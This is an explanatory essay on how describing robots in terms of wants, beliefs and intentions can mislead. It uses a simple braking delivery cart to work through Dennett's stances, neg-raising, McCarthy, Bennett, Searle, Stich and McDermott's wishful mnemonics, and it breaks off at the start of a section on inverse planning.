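# How talk of what robots want and intend can mislead

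## What the sentence "the robot didn't want to hit it" claims

People often explain what a robot does in the words they use for one another. They say that a vacuum cleaner wants to get back to its dock, or that a warehouse robot saw a pallet and decided to wait. A description in terms of wants, beliefs, intentions or other mental states is mentalistic. A mechanistic description of the same behaviour refers only to sensors, rules, computations and motors. Mentalistic talk about robots is common, and *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, by Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, is a systematic review of research on it. Such talk may be harmless, but it may also lead someone to expect abilities that a robot lacks, or to blame the robot for an accident that was a person's fault.

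A very simple robot is the best place to start, because nothing about it is mysterious. Take a delivery cart that carries parcels along a corridor. A laser scanner on its front measures the distance to whatever lies ahead, and the cart brakes when the scanner reads an obstacle within 0.8 metres. An engineer worked that number out. The cart travels at 1 m/s (*v*) and brakes at 1 m/s² (*a*), so it needs half a metre to stop. It takes 0.2 seconds to react (*t*), and in that time it rolls another 0.2 metres. The engineer added a margin (*m*) of 0.1 metres:

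*v*²/2*a* + *vt* + *m* = 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 metres

Somebody leaves a box in the corridor. The cart's scanner measures a distance of 0.8 metres, the brakes engage when the box is 0.6 metres away, and a second later the cart has stopped ten centimetres from the box. A bystander says, "The robot didn't want to hit it."

### Three descriptions of one stop

The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do, which he called stances. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) presents them in order of how much each leaves out.

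From the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do using its physical make-up and the laws of physics. According to DigiKey's *How Miniature Safety Laser Scanners Can Maximize Protection and Productivity*, a scanner of this type emits short pulses of infrared light and calculates distance from the time the reflection takes to return. At 0.8 metres, that is a little over five billionths of a second. A current then changes, the brake pads grip, and friction brings the robot to a stop.

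From the design stance, we predict a thing's behaviour from what its makers built it to do, assuming that it works. The makers built the cart to brake at 0.8 metres, so we predict that it will, without needing to know what its brake pads are made of. Safety rules tend to describe machines at this level. *Abschnitt 5.5*, a German work-safety text on transfer cars with laser scanners, requires the car to stop before its solid parts hit "the person or the obstacle".

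From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. One works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. The cart believes that there is a box in the way, wants to avoid a collision, and believes that braking will prevent one, so it brakes. Dennett gives the same kind of account of a chess computer, which will not take a knight because it would later lose a rook and "does not want that to happen". The prediction depends on a rationality assumption: that the system does what its ascribed beliefs and desires make it sensible to do. (Dennett's defence of the stance rests on how well it predicts.)

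All three stances give the same answer about the box when the floor is dry, but their predictions can differ when it is wet. Suppose water halves the cart's braking to 0.5 m/s². The cart now needs 1.3 metres to stop, but it still starts braking at 0.8 metres and hits the box at about 0.6 m/s. Someone who knows about the water and reasons from the physical stance predicts the collision, while someone reasoning from the design stance doesn't but can name the assumption that failed. Someone reasoning from the intentional stance may make a different mistake and expect the cart to slow down on a wet floor, as a person who disliked collisions would. The cart doesn't slow down. The description can be made to fit by adding that the cart didn't know the floor was wet, but people tend to think of this after the crash.

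Changing the speed causes the same problem. SICK's *Operating Instructions S300* (2020), the manual for a real safety scanner, warns that a vehicle's braking distance grows with the square of its speed. If somebody resets the cart to 2 m/s, it needs 2.0 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 2.5 metres, so a rule fixed at 0.8 metres would brake too late.

### What the bystander has committed herself to

Taken literally, her sentence only denies that the cart had a certain want, a denial that would also be true of the box or the floor. But English speakers routinely take "didn't want to" to mean "wanted not to", an inference that linguists call neg-raising. *Neg-raising in child language* (2015) gives the example "Zebra didn't want Frog to pick the pears", which people generally take to mean that Zebra wanted Frog not to pick them. The effect disappears when "tell" replaces "want", because "Zebra didn't tell Frog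 to pick the pears" doesn't suggest that Zebra told Frog not to pick them.

Linguists disagree about where the stronger meaning comes from. On one account, the negation starts out in the lower clause ("not to hit it") and moves up. Collins (2019) argues for the other account in *The polarity of clauses embedded under neg-raising predicates*, on which the negation stays where the speaker put it and the listener infers the stronger meaning. In a common version of that inference, the listener assumes that the cart either wanted to hit the box or wanted not to. The bystander has denied that it wanted to hit the box, so the listener concludes that it wanted not to. If this is right, the idea that the cart wanted something comes from the listener's assumption, which the bystander never stated.

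The assumption doesn't always hold. In *A Non-Lexical Approach to Neg-Raising*, Mirrazi and Zeijlstra (2021) give the case of great-grandparents who, unlike many people nowadays, "didn't want to spend a lot of time on the internet". Nobody concludes that they wanted to stay off it, because they had no attitude to the internet. A listener who is sure that carts have no wants can interpret the bystander's sentence in the same way, but one who has never thought about it will probably conclude that the cart wanted to avoid a collision. These observations concern sentences whose subjects are people and zebras, so applying them to carts is an extrapolation, though a natural one for a linguist to test.

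If she did mean that the cart wanted not to hit the box, she could still mean several things. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, sorts the possibilities. A realist thinks that the cart literally has a want. A reductionist thinks that something non-mental makes the sentence true, presumably the braking rule. A fictionalist thinks that the want exists within a story, and an agnostic has no view on whether it exists. An instrumentalist assumes the want in order to predict what the cart will do, much as one grants a premise for the sake of argument. Datteri counts this as a decision about method, separate from any belief about the robot.

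Researchers disagree about what "attributing" a mental state involves. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, hold that people can attribute mental states without taking any position on whether those states are real. In their example, viewers explain Donald Duck's chase after the chipmunks stealing his popcorn by his anger, though they know he has none. Datteri replies that to attribute a want to a robot is to believe that the robot has it, so attribution without commitment makes no sense. Much of this looks like a disagreement over a word, since Datteri accepts that a person can utter the sentence without holding the belief, which is the point that matters for the bystander. The looser usage is more practical because a researcher can record what people ascribe to a robot without first settling what they believe. On that usage, mental state attribution means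 ascribing a belief, desire or intention to something, whether or not one thinks it has one.

Thellman and Ziemke also complain that researchers conflate four questions: whether robots have minds, whether people think they do, which mental states people ascribe to them, and whether ascribing those states helps anyone predict what a robot will do. The bystander's remark is evidence about which states people ascribe, but weak evidence, at best, on the other three questions.

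### What a listener may infer

Someone who was not in the corridor has only her words to go on. Compare this person with someone who has heard only the braking rule. From the bystander's sentence, a listener may infer any of the following, and none of them follows from the rule:

1. The cart recognised a box. (Capability)
2. It would avoid contact by other means too. (Capability)
3. It weighed contact against something else. (Capability)
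4. It could have chosen otherwise. (Responsibility)
5. It is a candidate for praise or blame. (Responsibility)

The sentence implies that the robot recognised the obstacle, which the cart doesn't need to do in order to brake. Its scanner supplies a distance, and a box, a table leg and a human leg at 0.8 metres all set off the same braking. In the manual for another of its scanners, SICK advises that a resolution of 70 millimetres, fine enough to pick up a leg, is sufficient for detecting people from a moving vehicle. The manual's calculations include only the vehicle's speed because they assume that the pedestrian recognises the danger and stands still.

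Dennett similarly concedes that a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. At most, one could say it believes that some A is too F, since the same mechanism, wired up differently, could regulate the water in a tank. Recognising a thing also means recognising it *as* something. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, a woman called Ava believes that Hesperus is shining but not that Phosphorus is, because she doesn't know that both names refer to one planet. A porter can likewise recognise a box without realising that it is the parcel he has been looking for. The braking rule allows no such difference, because it applies to whatever is there.

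The inference that the cart will use other means to avoid a collision is the one most likely to get somebody hurt. A person who doesn't want a collision can step aside, back up, or shout, but the cart has only one response to one reading. If someone pushes the box towards the cart while it is standing still, the cart will stay where it is and the box will hit it. Anyone who thinks the cart has a general aversion to collisions will also wrongly expect it to allow for the wet floor.

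The cart doesn't weigh hitting something against other outcomes, such as arriving late, though "didn't want to" suggests that it does. The formula for its braking distance has no term for lateness or for the value of what lies ahead, so the cart brakes as hard for an empty carton as for a child. A listener who imagines a trade-off might wrongly expect the cart to accept a scrape to avoid something worse.

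Anyone with the cart, a box and a bucket of water could check these three claims in an afternoon. They might well be true of a different machine, such as one with a camera and software that plans a way round obstacles. The claims about responsibility are harder to test. An engineer can establish whether the cart had an alternative to braking, but no measurement will settle whether having such an alternative is enough for blame, because that depends on what people require of a thing before they hold it responsible.

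This cart brakes whenever it gets a reading under 0.8 metres. The engineer, not the cart, could have done otherwise, for example by choosing a margin of 0.3 metres. People do not seem to mention choice much when they explain robots. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations cited perception, desire or thinking. Very few cited choice or feeling, and only two explicitly mentioned an alternative course of action. But this shows only what people volunteer, and a listener could still assume that the cart had a choice and say so if asked.

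Talk of a robot's choices leads easily to praise and blame. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, moral evaluation is mainly concerned with intentional actions, although people sometimes deserve blame for unintentional ones, as when a drunk driver kills someone by accident. What an agent wanted therefore matters a good deal to how people judge it. If the cart does hit the box one day, "it didn't want to" will sound like an excuse, which is irrelevant when the open question is who mopped the floor or changed the speed. The German rules for transfer cars require someone to find and remove the cause of a stop, and then acknowledge the restart by hand.

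### Terms that are easy to confuse

Intentionality, in philosophy, is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about a box. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, offers "aboutness" as the nearest synonym. The term covers much more than acting on purpose. Beliefs, hopes, fears and judgements all have intentionality, and so do intentions, which have a special role in bringing about action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the word to the Latin *tendere* and the image of the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Thellman and Ziemke cite John Searle's remark that German has two quite different words, *Intentionalität* and *Absicht*, for what English calls "intentionality" and "intention", a pair that almost anyone would mix up.

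A bystander who says "it thought there was a box" ascribes a state with intentionality to the cart but says nothing about purpose. Such a state can be about something that doesn't exist. A person can fear a box that isn't there, for example, although the cart can't hit one. If dust set off the scanner in an empty corridor, people would naturally make the same remark about the cart. The mechanistic version is that the scanner returned a short distance with no obstacle in front of it. The "intentional" in "intentional stance" has this wide sense, which is why the stance covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions.

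Anthropomorphism is the ascription of human characteristics of any kind to things that are not human. Naming the cart or thinking its front end looks grumpy is anthropomorphism, and neither helps to predict where the cart will stop. Anthropomorphism therefore covers more than taking the intentional stance towards a machine. The stance is also not always anthropomorphic, since people take it towards each other. The two are not always easy to tell apart in practice, and Dennett himself calls the belief-and-desire account of a thermostat "anthropomorphizing".

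Folk psychology is the everyday explanation of action by beliefs and desires, together with the ideas behind it, such as that tired people are irritable or that robots have no minds. Thellman and Ziemke, following Dennett, distinguish these ideas from the craft of using them. The intentional stance is that craft, and the bystander practices it when she uses her folk psychology to predict or explain what the cart does.

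Theory of mind is the capacity to represent others' mental states, and she had it before she ever saw a cart. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) consulted a panel of researchers and recommended calling this capacity "mentalizing" and keeping "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, using folk-psychological knowledge and rules of thumb. Eighty per cent of the panel agreed with that narrower definition, but *At the heart of human communication* (2025) still gives the capacity as the general meaning of "theory of mind".

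Roboticists have taken over both the term and the premise that behaviour comes from hidden internal states, which an observer has to work out to explain or predict it. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) identifies this premise well beyond the research that cites theory of mind by name. The premise implies that a robot becomes understandable by revealing the states that caused its behaviour. For the cart, the relevant state is a distance reading, which the maker could display on a small screen next to the number 0.8.

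## Philosophical tests for saying that a machine wants something

If a screen showed the cart's distance reading next to the number 0.8, people in the corridor could see why it stopped. Some people would still say that it didn't want to hit the box. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, credits even a thermostat with three beliefs and a goal in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979). Dennett accepts the thermostat example too, though he calls it a gag. Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, agrees with Dennett on most things but proposes a condition that neither a thermostat nor the cart meets. The disagreement is over how much a machine must be able to do before it is right to say that it wants something.

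### Working out what a thing ought to want

In *True Believers*, Dennett gives a procedure that anyone can try on anything. One works out what the thing ought to believe, then what it ought to want, and finally what it would do as a result. He also gives rules for deciding what it ought to believe and want. It ought to believe all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience so far has made available. Dennett doesn't know the ratio of spectacle wearers to trouser wearers in a room he is sitting in, though he could easily count them, because the ratio is of no interest to him. False beliefs need a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool is right that he is in a bar and that he seems to see a snake. The list of desires starts with such things as survival, food, comfort and the absence of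 pain, then adds whatever the thing takes to be good for it or the best means to something else it wants. One starts by assuming that the thing is perfectly rational and revises downward as circumstances dictate.

The cart exists to deliver parcels, so it ought to want to arrive with the parcels and itself undamaged. Its scanner has registered a distance, so it ought to believe that something is in the way. The procedure correctly predicts that the cart will stop. It also works when the floor is wet. The cart has no moisture sensor and cannot detect the water, so it should not be assigned the belief that the floor is wet. Without that belief, the procedure predicts that the cart will brake in its usual place, which it does, and it hits the box.

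While the cart was sliding, its scanner kept measuring, and the distances fell to zero when they should have levelled off at ten centimetres. This information was available to the cart and highly relevant to its interests, so under Dennett's rule the cart now believes that its stops are running long. A rational agent with that belief would brake sooner, but on the next wet day the cart brakes at 0.8 metres again. Dennett admits that his rule attributes somewhat too many beliefs, since people forget even important things, so one could attribute fewer and say that the cart forgets everything. But anyone who does this is then using the cart's braking rule to work out what the cart believes.

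### A story that fits and predicts nothing new

Dennett worries that his intentional strategy might work on anything. He considers the lectern in the hall where he is speaking. Suppose that it is fully rational, believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world, and wants above all to stay there. We would correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett disqualifies the lectern anyway. Everybody already knew that it would not move, so the story added no predictive power, and he had made up the beliefs and desires to fit the result. But he says that the intentional strategy is often the only practical one for people, animals and computers.

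A description therefore has to improve on the predictions people could make without it. "It doesn't want to hit things" helps the bystander who has never heard of the 0.8 metres, since she might otherwise expect a heavy object on wheels to keep rolling. It doesn't help the engineer. But it would be odd if whether the cart wants something depended on what the observer knows. Dennett agrees, and calls it intolerable that a thing should be a believer from one observer's point of view and not from a cleverer observer's. He answers that people are free to adopt the stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact.

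This is correct but incomplete, and it fits poorly with his reason for rejecting the lectern, which was what the people in the hall already knew. A better test would leave out the audience and compare the best mentalistic description of a thing with the best mechanistic one across many situations. Other researchers have since expressed comparisons of this kind in terms of probabilities. The lectern fails this test whatever the audience knows. The cart does almost as badly, because "it brakes below 0.8 metres" is shorter than any list of beliefs and desires and also correctly describes its braking on wet days.

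Dennett is untroubled that the strategy works a little even on things it suits poorly, such as apple trees, some varieties of which are "cautious about concluding that it is spring", and lightning. An electrician once told him that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path, so you can protect a water pump by making a better path more obvious to the lightning.

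McCarthy's *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983) offers a more usable standard for everyday speech, which is that anthropomorphism is a good idea when it expresses something that could not be said as conveniently another way. His bad example is a person who shouts "This terminal hates me!" and bashes it. His good example is an electric blanket's instructions, which warn that a control left on a radiator will "think" the entire room is hot and turn the blanket down. McCarthy would have let the manufacturer drop the quotation marks around "think". The owner can learn from this warning what will go wrong and where to put the control, whereas nothing useful follows from saying that the terminal hates someone.

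When dust on the scanner has stopped the cart in an empty corridor, "it thinks there's something in front of it" is good anthropomorphism by this standard, because a porter who hears it will know to wipe the scanner. The bystander's sentence about the box is harder to defend, because "it brakes when something gets close" is about as convenient and gives a listener much less to misunderstand.

### What a thermostat's beliefs are about

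Dennett says that treating a thermostat as a believer is a "largely innocuous crutch" for people of limited mechanical aptitude, and that engineers can do without it. But he adds that even the cleverest engineers find it practically impossible to think clearly about a remote-controlled space probe without lapsing into talk of trying and wanting. McCarthy ascribes three beliefs to a thermostat, that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is OK, and the goal that the room should be OK. He doesn't ascribe to it any beliefs about the weather, who won the battle of Waterloo or its own beliefs. He says he insists on the example partly to provoke people who regard such talk as sloppy.

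Dennett withdraws most of this with his example of the water tank. One of the thermostat's states is about a particular boiler only because somebody attached the thermostat to that boiler. The same is true of the cart. If an engineer mounted its scanner over a grain hopper, pointing down, and connected the output to the conveyor belt, the unchanged circuit would stop the belt when the grain came within 0.8 metres. So words like "box" and "collision" describe where the engineer installed the circuit.

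Dennett then improves the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to conclude that a house in Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It now also chooses the fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. An inner state that used to have one cause and one effect now has several possible causes and plays a part in several decisions. The device also becomes much harder to put to another use. Nobody could expect it to work over a water tank, and if somebody moved it to a different house, its sensors would detect the difference and its states would change accordingly.

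When a device fits its surroundings closely enough, people say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in. Dennett thinks there is "no magic moment" at which this becomes true. Human beings are at the far end of the same scale. To swap a person's world for another without the person noticing, one would need a planet almost identical to Earth.

Being tied tightly to one use isn't enough for a device to have beliefs. A key that opens only one lock is also very hard to reuse, and it has no beliefs about the lock. Unlike the key, the improved thermostat is versatile, because it has several ways of getting information and several ways of acting on it. Bennett also looks for this versatility when deciding whether something has wants.

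### Legitimate and useful ascriptions

McCarthy distinguishes between legitimate and useful ascriptions of beliefs and wants to machines. An ascription is legitimate if it gives a listener the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful if it helps someone understand the machine's structure, explain or predict its behavior, or repair or improve it. He considers it legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat, but concedes that doing so is "of modest intellectual benefit", since anyone can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. Ascribing beliefs and wants is most useful for machines whose workings people know very incompletely.

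Ascribing beliefs to a machine can be useful even to somebody who has its entire program on paper, because the program's state at a given moment is usually hard to observe and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. When a computer shared by many users refuses to run someone's program, McCarthy suggests that perhaps the system believes that he doesn't want to run, that he has just run, or that he has used up his quota. Somebody who knows surprisingly little about the system can test each of these. When the upstairs of McCarthy's own house got too hot, the cause was a stuck valve. Asking whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed that it was cold up there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed that the water was too cold, still gave people two places to look and a way of ruling them out.

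He would still ascribe knowledge to a thermostat after someone had cut its wires to the furnace, because the ascription might help with the repair. The same goes for the cart. If a cable to the brakes has snapped but the scanner still works, a mechanic who hears "it knows there's a box there but it can't stop" will know to check the braking system rather than the scanner.

The bystander's sentence does worse on legitimacy. When said of a person, "she didn't want to hit the box" implies that she would have steered or shouted if braking had not been enough, and that she would have taken more care on a wet floor. It implies the same about the cart, and there it is false. A more limited want might pass the test. McCarthy prefers the most economical set of beliefs that accounts for what a machine does (which is also how he avoids ascribing any to stones), and one could extend this to goals. One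 could then say that the cart wants its brakes on whenever something is within 0.8 metres. It always acts on this want, on wet or dry floors, at any speed, and even when somebody pushes a box into it. But the want only restates the braking rule, and anyone who ascribes it will predict exactly what the engineer predicts, so the ascription adds as little to prediction as it did for the lectern.

McCarthy would probably not mind a test that a thermostat can pass. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he complains that Dennett's criteria are too strong, and says that accepting them would be like starting the number system at 2 to convince sceptics that numbers make sense. In this comparison, the thermostat is the 1, or perhaps the 2. Including trivial cases is sensible for someone building a theory, since it tends to make the theory work more smoothly. But a person in a corridor who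 hears that the cart "wants" something doesn't have the theory, and will take the word in its usual sense.

### One stimulus and one response

Bennett thinks that a tighter condition would save Dennett from "skidding down to where the thermostats are". He asks why anyone would explain what an animal does by its wants when a chemical explanation is deeper and more precise. His answer is that wants group together episodes that chemistry would leave scattered. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many different signs, and no chemical description covers just those episodes. Bennett's unity condition is therefore that mentalistic terms are justified only if they unify behaviour that no single mechanism covers. He also considers three other answers. The first is that some movements have no chemical explanation, which nobody now believes. The second is that we often don't know the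 chemistry, which is true but makes talk of wants a stopgap. The third is that such talk needs no justification, which is how Dennett sometimes sounds to his critics.

Bennett's example is an animal with tentacles that lives in water. Suppose one sentence covers everything it does about food: whenever it detects a trace of chemical C, it waves its tentacles and then brings them towards its mouth. Then there is no reason to say that it wants food or thinks that food is near. For Bennett, talk of wanting food needs a wider pattern, in which the situations where the animal acts have nothing in common except that it can do something that will get it food, and its movements have nothing in common except that they result in its getting food. Nobody could then say which situations and which movements belong together without using the notion of food.

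That version would fit only an animal that never made a mistake, so he loosens it. Each situation has to seem to the animal like situations in which it really could get food, and the animal has to move in a way that would probably have worked in those. So a frog-like creature that snaps at a scrap of bark can still be trying to catch flies.

One sentence covers everything the cart does: it brakes whenever the scanner reads less than 0.8 metres. This includes braking for dust in the empty corridor, because the scanner returned a short reading there too. We can explain the cart's whole history without mentioning collisions, so that history doesn't support saying that the cart "wants" to avoid them.

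Other behaviour would support it. Imagine a second robot in the same corridor, with the following record.

| Situation | What the robot picks up | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| A box in a wide corridor | A shape ahead, free floor beside it | Steers round it |
| A box in a narrow corridor | A shape ahead, walls on both sides | Stops and backs out |
| A trolley rolling towards it while it is parked | A shape that is getting bigger | Moves out of the way |
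| A wet floor, nothing ahead | Wheels that slipped at the last stop | Slows down before the corner |
| A porter walking backwards | A person's back | Sounds its horn |

In every row, the robot could do something to prevent a collision and did it, though no single sensor reading or movement appears in all of them. If the robot now swerves around a shadow that looks like a box, that mistake also fits the pattern.

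An engineer could have written five separate rules, one for each row of the table. We can test for this by trying something that isn't in the table, such as a carton sliding off a shelf. A robot with five rules will get out of the carton's way only by luck. Bennett says that attributing wants lets us make predictions like "It will go after that rabbit somehow", which give the goal but not the means. There will be cases in between, and Bennett accepts that attributing wants can be more or less justified, but he insists that for some things it isn't justified at all.

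His method also helps to decide which want to ascribe. A monkey that gives a warning cry might want its companions to believe that there is a leopard nearby, or might only want them to climb a tree. To decide between these, one needs situations in which the two wants would lead to different behavior. For the second robot, one could hang a plastic curtain across the corridor. If the robot pushes through the curtain but goes round a glass vase, it is avoiding damage, and it would be wrong to say that "it didn't want to touch anything".

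Bennett's condition is more relevant to the bystander than McCarthy's thermostat argument, because she is dealing with one cart. McCarthy points out that across all possible thermostats, the ascribed beliefs stay much the same while the mechanisms for measuring temperature vary. One could likewise build the cart with ultrasound, or with a rubber bumper and a switch, and "it stops for obstacles" would be true of every version though they shared no single mechanism. This suggests an objection to Bennett, but it groups different machines together, which the design stance already does, since their makers built them all to stop. McCarthy himself later wrote something close to Bennett's condition in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, where he says that if a machine may do something we didn't know about but can later explain by a goal, we have no choice but to say that it is "trying".

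The condition is hard to apply in practice because it requires knowing a machine's repertoire. The bystander has seen only one stop, which would have looked the same from either robot.

### The objection that as-if wants are not wants

The philosopher John Searle rejects behaviour as a test of whether something has wants. He holds that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality, so a thing may behave exactly as if it wanted something and still want nothing. In McCarthy's version of Searle's best-known argument, a person who knows no Chinese memorises a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. The rules cover only the characters, not their meaning. People give him sentences in Chinese, and his replies are so apt that they can't tell him from an intelligent Chinese speaker. Because the person still understands no Chinese, Searle concludes that a computer, which also only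 follows rules, understands nothing. If the argument works, it works against Bennett as well as Dennett, because both judge by behaviour.

McCarthy replies that Searle doesn't distinguish the hardware (the person) from the process (the set of rules). McCarthy would say that the set of rules understands Chinese even though the person doesn't. On this view, the person's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nothing in the story understands it. But the reply isn't an argument that the rules do understand Chinese, and anyone who already found that idea absurd will probably still find it so.

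Dennett doesn't try to separate things that really have beliefs from things that people merely find it useful to treat as if they did. He expects that the job would either be "a Sisyphean labor" or be ended by fiat. According to Bennett, he also attacks the assumption that an animal's wants are facts about the animal alone, which one could in principle discover by studying only the animal. Bennett agrees, since what an animal wants depends partly on what it would do in other surroundings. But Dennett also holds that a machine has desires only by virtue of what its owners want it for, and Bennett is not convinced. If Dennett is right, any desire the cart has depends on what the people who run it want it for.

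Whether or not Searle's objection is right, the second robot will get out of the way of the trolley and the cart will slide into the box. A person who expects the robot to move is therefore not mistaken about its abilities, even if Searle is right that it wants nothing. The objection matters much more when deciding whether a machine could deserve blame or have interests that anyone should respect.

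### People who get their sums wrong

Stephen Stich objects instead that people don't ascribe beliefs the way Dennett describes. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an older essay reprinted in his collected papers, Stich (2011) disputes Dennett's claim that when a prediction fails, people look for missing information or unexpected goals before they question anyone's rationality. In his example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little change. Stich supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, rather than that he values a quarter at 23 cents or is a cheat.

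An ideally rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so it never gets a sum wrong. It also never makes the mistake of Stich's astronaut, who can see an asteroid through the window but forgets to allow for its gravity. Stich argues that if people replaced their ordinary notion of belief with one that assumes ideal rationality, they could no longer explain such mistakes, and they would lose many excuses too. He imagines a safety engineer, Oscar, who failed to prevent an explosion. Oscar's data logically entailed that there was danger, but nobody proved the theorem needed to show this until six months after the accident. Everyone would excuse Oscar, but an ideal reasoner would have had no excuse, because it would have deduced the danger from the same data.

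*True Believers* offers a partial reply. Dennett only starts by assuming perfect rationality, and he is content if the agent is rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter at the moment. But he doesn't say how far to revise that assumption or in which direction, and he sets aside the harder cases of irrationality. Stich, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, suggests that we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation, and the self we imagine makes ordinary human mistakes. This is a more believable account of how people interpret each other than Dennett's starting point.

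Talk of what robots want can mislead someone who expects them to fail as she does. She will be ready for a moment's inattention or a slightly misjudged distance, but on a wet morning the cart brakes at precisely the usual distance and hits the box every time, which isn't much like any human failing. Stich also observes that when somebody's lapse is incomprehensible, as when a man watches a red light flash and doesn't order the evacuation he has memorised, people look first for a hidden motive. Whether they do the same with robots is an empirical question, and his examples are all about people.

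Good design doesn't guarantee true beliefs either. Dennett holds that evolution designed people to believe what they ought to believe. Stich objects to arguments of this sort by pointing out that an animal that falls ill once and then treats every similar food as poisonous will have many false beliefs but may do very well. Engineers have the same reason to prefer false alarms to missed obstacles. A cart that stops for dust wrongly detects an obstacle, but it may be working as its makers intended.

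### Whether the want is really there

Critics call Dennett an instrumentalist, meaning that he treats beliefs and desires as tools for prediction and not as things inside the believer. Stich says Dennett calls himself one, and quotes him describing beliefs and desires as "idealized fictions" in a calculus for predicting and explaining action. In one of Dennett's thought experiments, two robots, Ruth and Sally, both act like a woman called Mary. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's, while Sally's program produces the same actions by a different computation. Mary's beliefs and desires predict both robots' actions equally well, so ascribing them to a robot does not describe how it works. Stich explains that the view is attractive because, if a belief is not a state of the brain, no discovery about the brain can show that people have no beliefs or threaten the notion of a responsible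 agent.

In *True Believers*, however, Dennett claims to be a mild realist. He argues for this by imagining Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do by tracking particles, and who have never thought of treating anybody as an agent. When they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, they predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they miss that a vast number of other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett calls this a real pattern, which is there whether or not anyone notices it.

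He then imagines a Martian and an Earthling competing to make predictions. They overhear a telephone call in which Mrs Gardner learns that her husband is bringing his boss home to dinner and asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will arrive within the hour with two people in it, one carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but he needs an enormous calculation that covers even the car's slowing at an intersection five miles away, and the Earthling's success without one looks like magic to him.

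Dennett is a realist about the pattern in what people do. He treats the claim that the brain contains a matching pattern of sentence-like states as a separate hypothesis that could turn out false, though he suspects that some version of it is true. He also differs from a stronger realist over muddled cases, such as people who deceive themselves. The stronger realist thinks that such a person definitely believes one thing or the other, while Dennett thinks that there may be no fact of the matter, and that this would itself be an objective fact.

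Bennett would separate the question of whether statements like "the dog wants to go out" are true from the question of whether there are such things as desires. The statements might be true even if the noun "desire" is misleading. This distinction is useful when talking about machines, because saying "the cart has a desire to avoid collisions" can lead people to look for a part that isn't there.

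In this corridor, the engineer shows a real pattern of the stockbroker's kind, but the cart does not. A Martian who knew the braking rule and the state of the floor would have missed nothing about the cart. But he would not have known that the engineer set the distance at 0.8 metres to protect people and boxes, and might have fitted a rubber bumper if scanners had cost too much. The engineer would have used different means to the same end, which is the pattern that justifies talk of wanting.

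### Naming the parts of a program

The engineer also has to name the braking routine, and `avoid_collision` is an obvious choice. The computer scientist Drew McDermott warned against such names, which he called wishful mnemonics, in his 1976 paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Ireson-Paine, in an appreciation with the same title, explains them as names for what the programmer would like the program to do, rather than for what it does. McDermott's chief example is a researcher who calls the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND". McDermott says that this researcher is begging the question until proven innocent, and that he may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself" (quoted in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023).

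Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, revived McDermott's warning to help explain why AI researchers make overconfident predictions. A report on a workshop where she spoke, *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that it is "reading" them, and then come to believe, without looking closely, that it does something much like what human readers do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the warning fifty years after McDermott, but allows such terms as shorthand when their scope is explicit.

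One of McCarthy's reasons for ascribing beliefs and goals to a program is that they are probably close to what its designer had in mind, so ascribing them makes the program easier to debug. McDermott worries, however, that they also reflect what the designer only hoped the program would do. A routine's name saves everybody time if it is accurate, but hides the fault if the routine doesn't work as named. A programmer who finds `avoid_collision` a year later has some reason to think that somebody has already dealt with wet floors.

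He proposed calling the loop "G0034" and then seeing whether the researcher could convince himself or anyone else that G0034 implemented any part of understanding. In the cart, G0034 applies the brakes if a distance is less than 0.8 metres. Someone who read those lines without the old name would probably say that the routine brakes for nearby objects, and might then ask what happens when the cart is moving faster. A program with thousands of names like G0034 would be very hard to maintain, but `brake_below_80_cm` is no more wishful, and a colleague could still find it.

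## Formal models that compare a goal-based description with a mechanical one

`avoid_collision` and `brake_below_80_cm` can name the same lines of code, but they suggest different predictions about the cart. Someone who can't read the code can still watch the cart and ask which name predicts its behaviour better. Researchers have developed mathematical methods for making this comparison. These methods are stricter than conversation because anyone who uses them has to write down what a thing with a given goal would do.

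### Working backwards from behaviour to a goal

A woman walking down a street suddenly pauses, turns and runs the other way. Perhaps she changed her mind, or perhaps she had just posted a letter and was rushing to her next errand. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use this example to introduce a model of how people work out one another's goals. Planning starts with a goal and arrives at actions. Inverse planning starts with the actions and uses Bayes' rule to get back to the goal:

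P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

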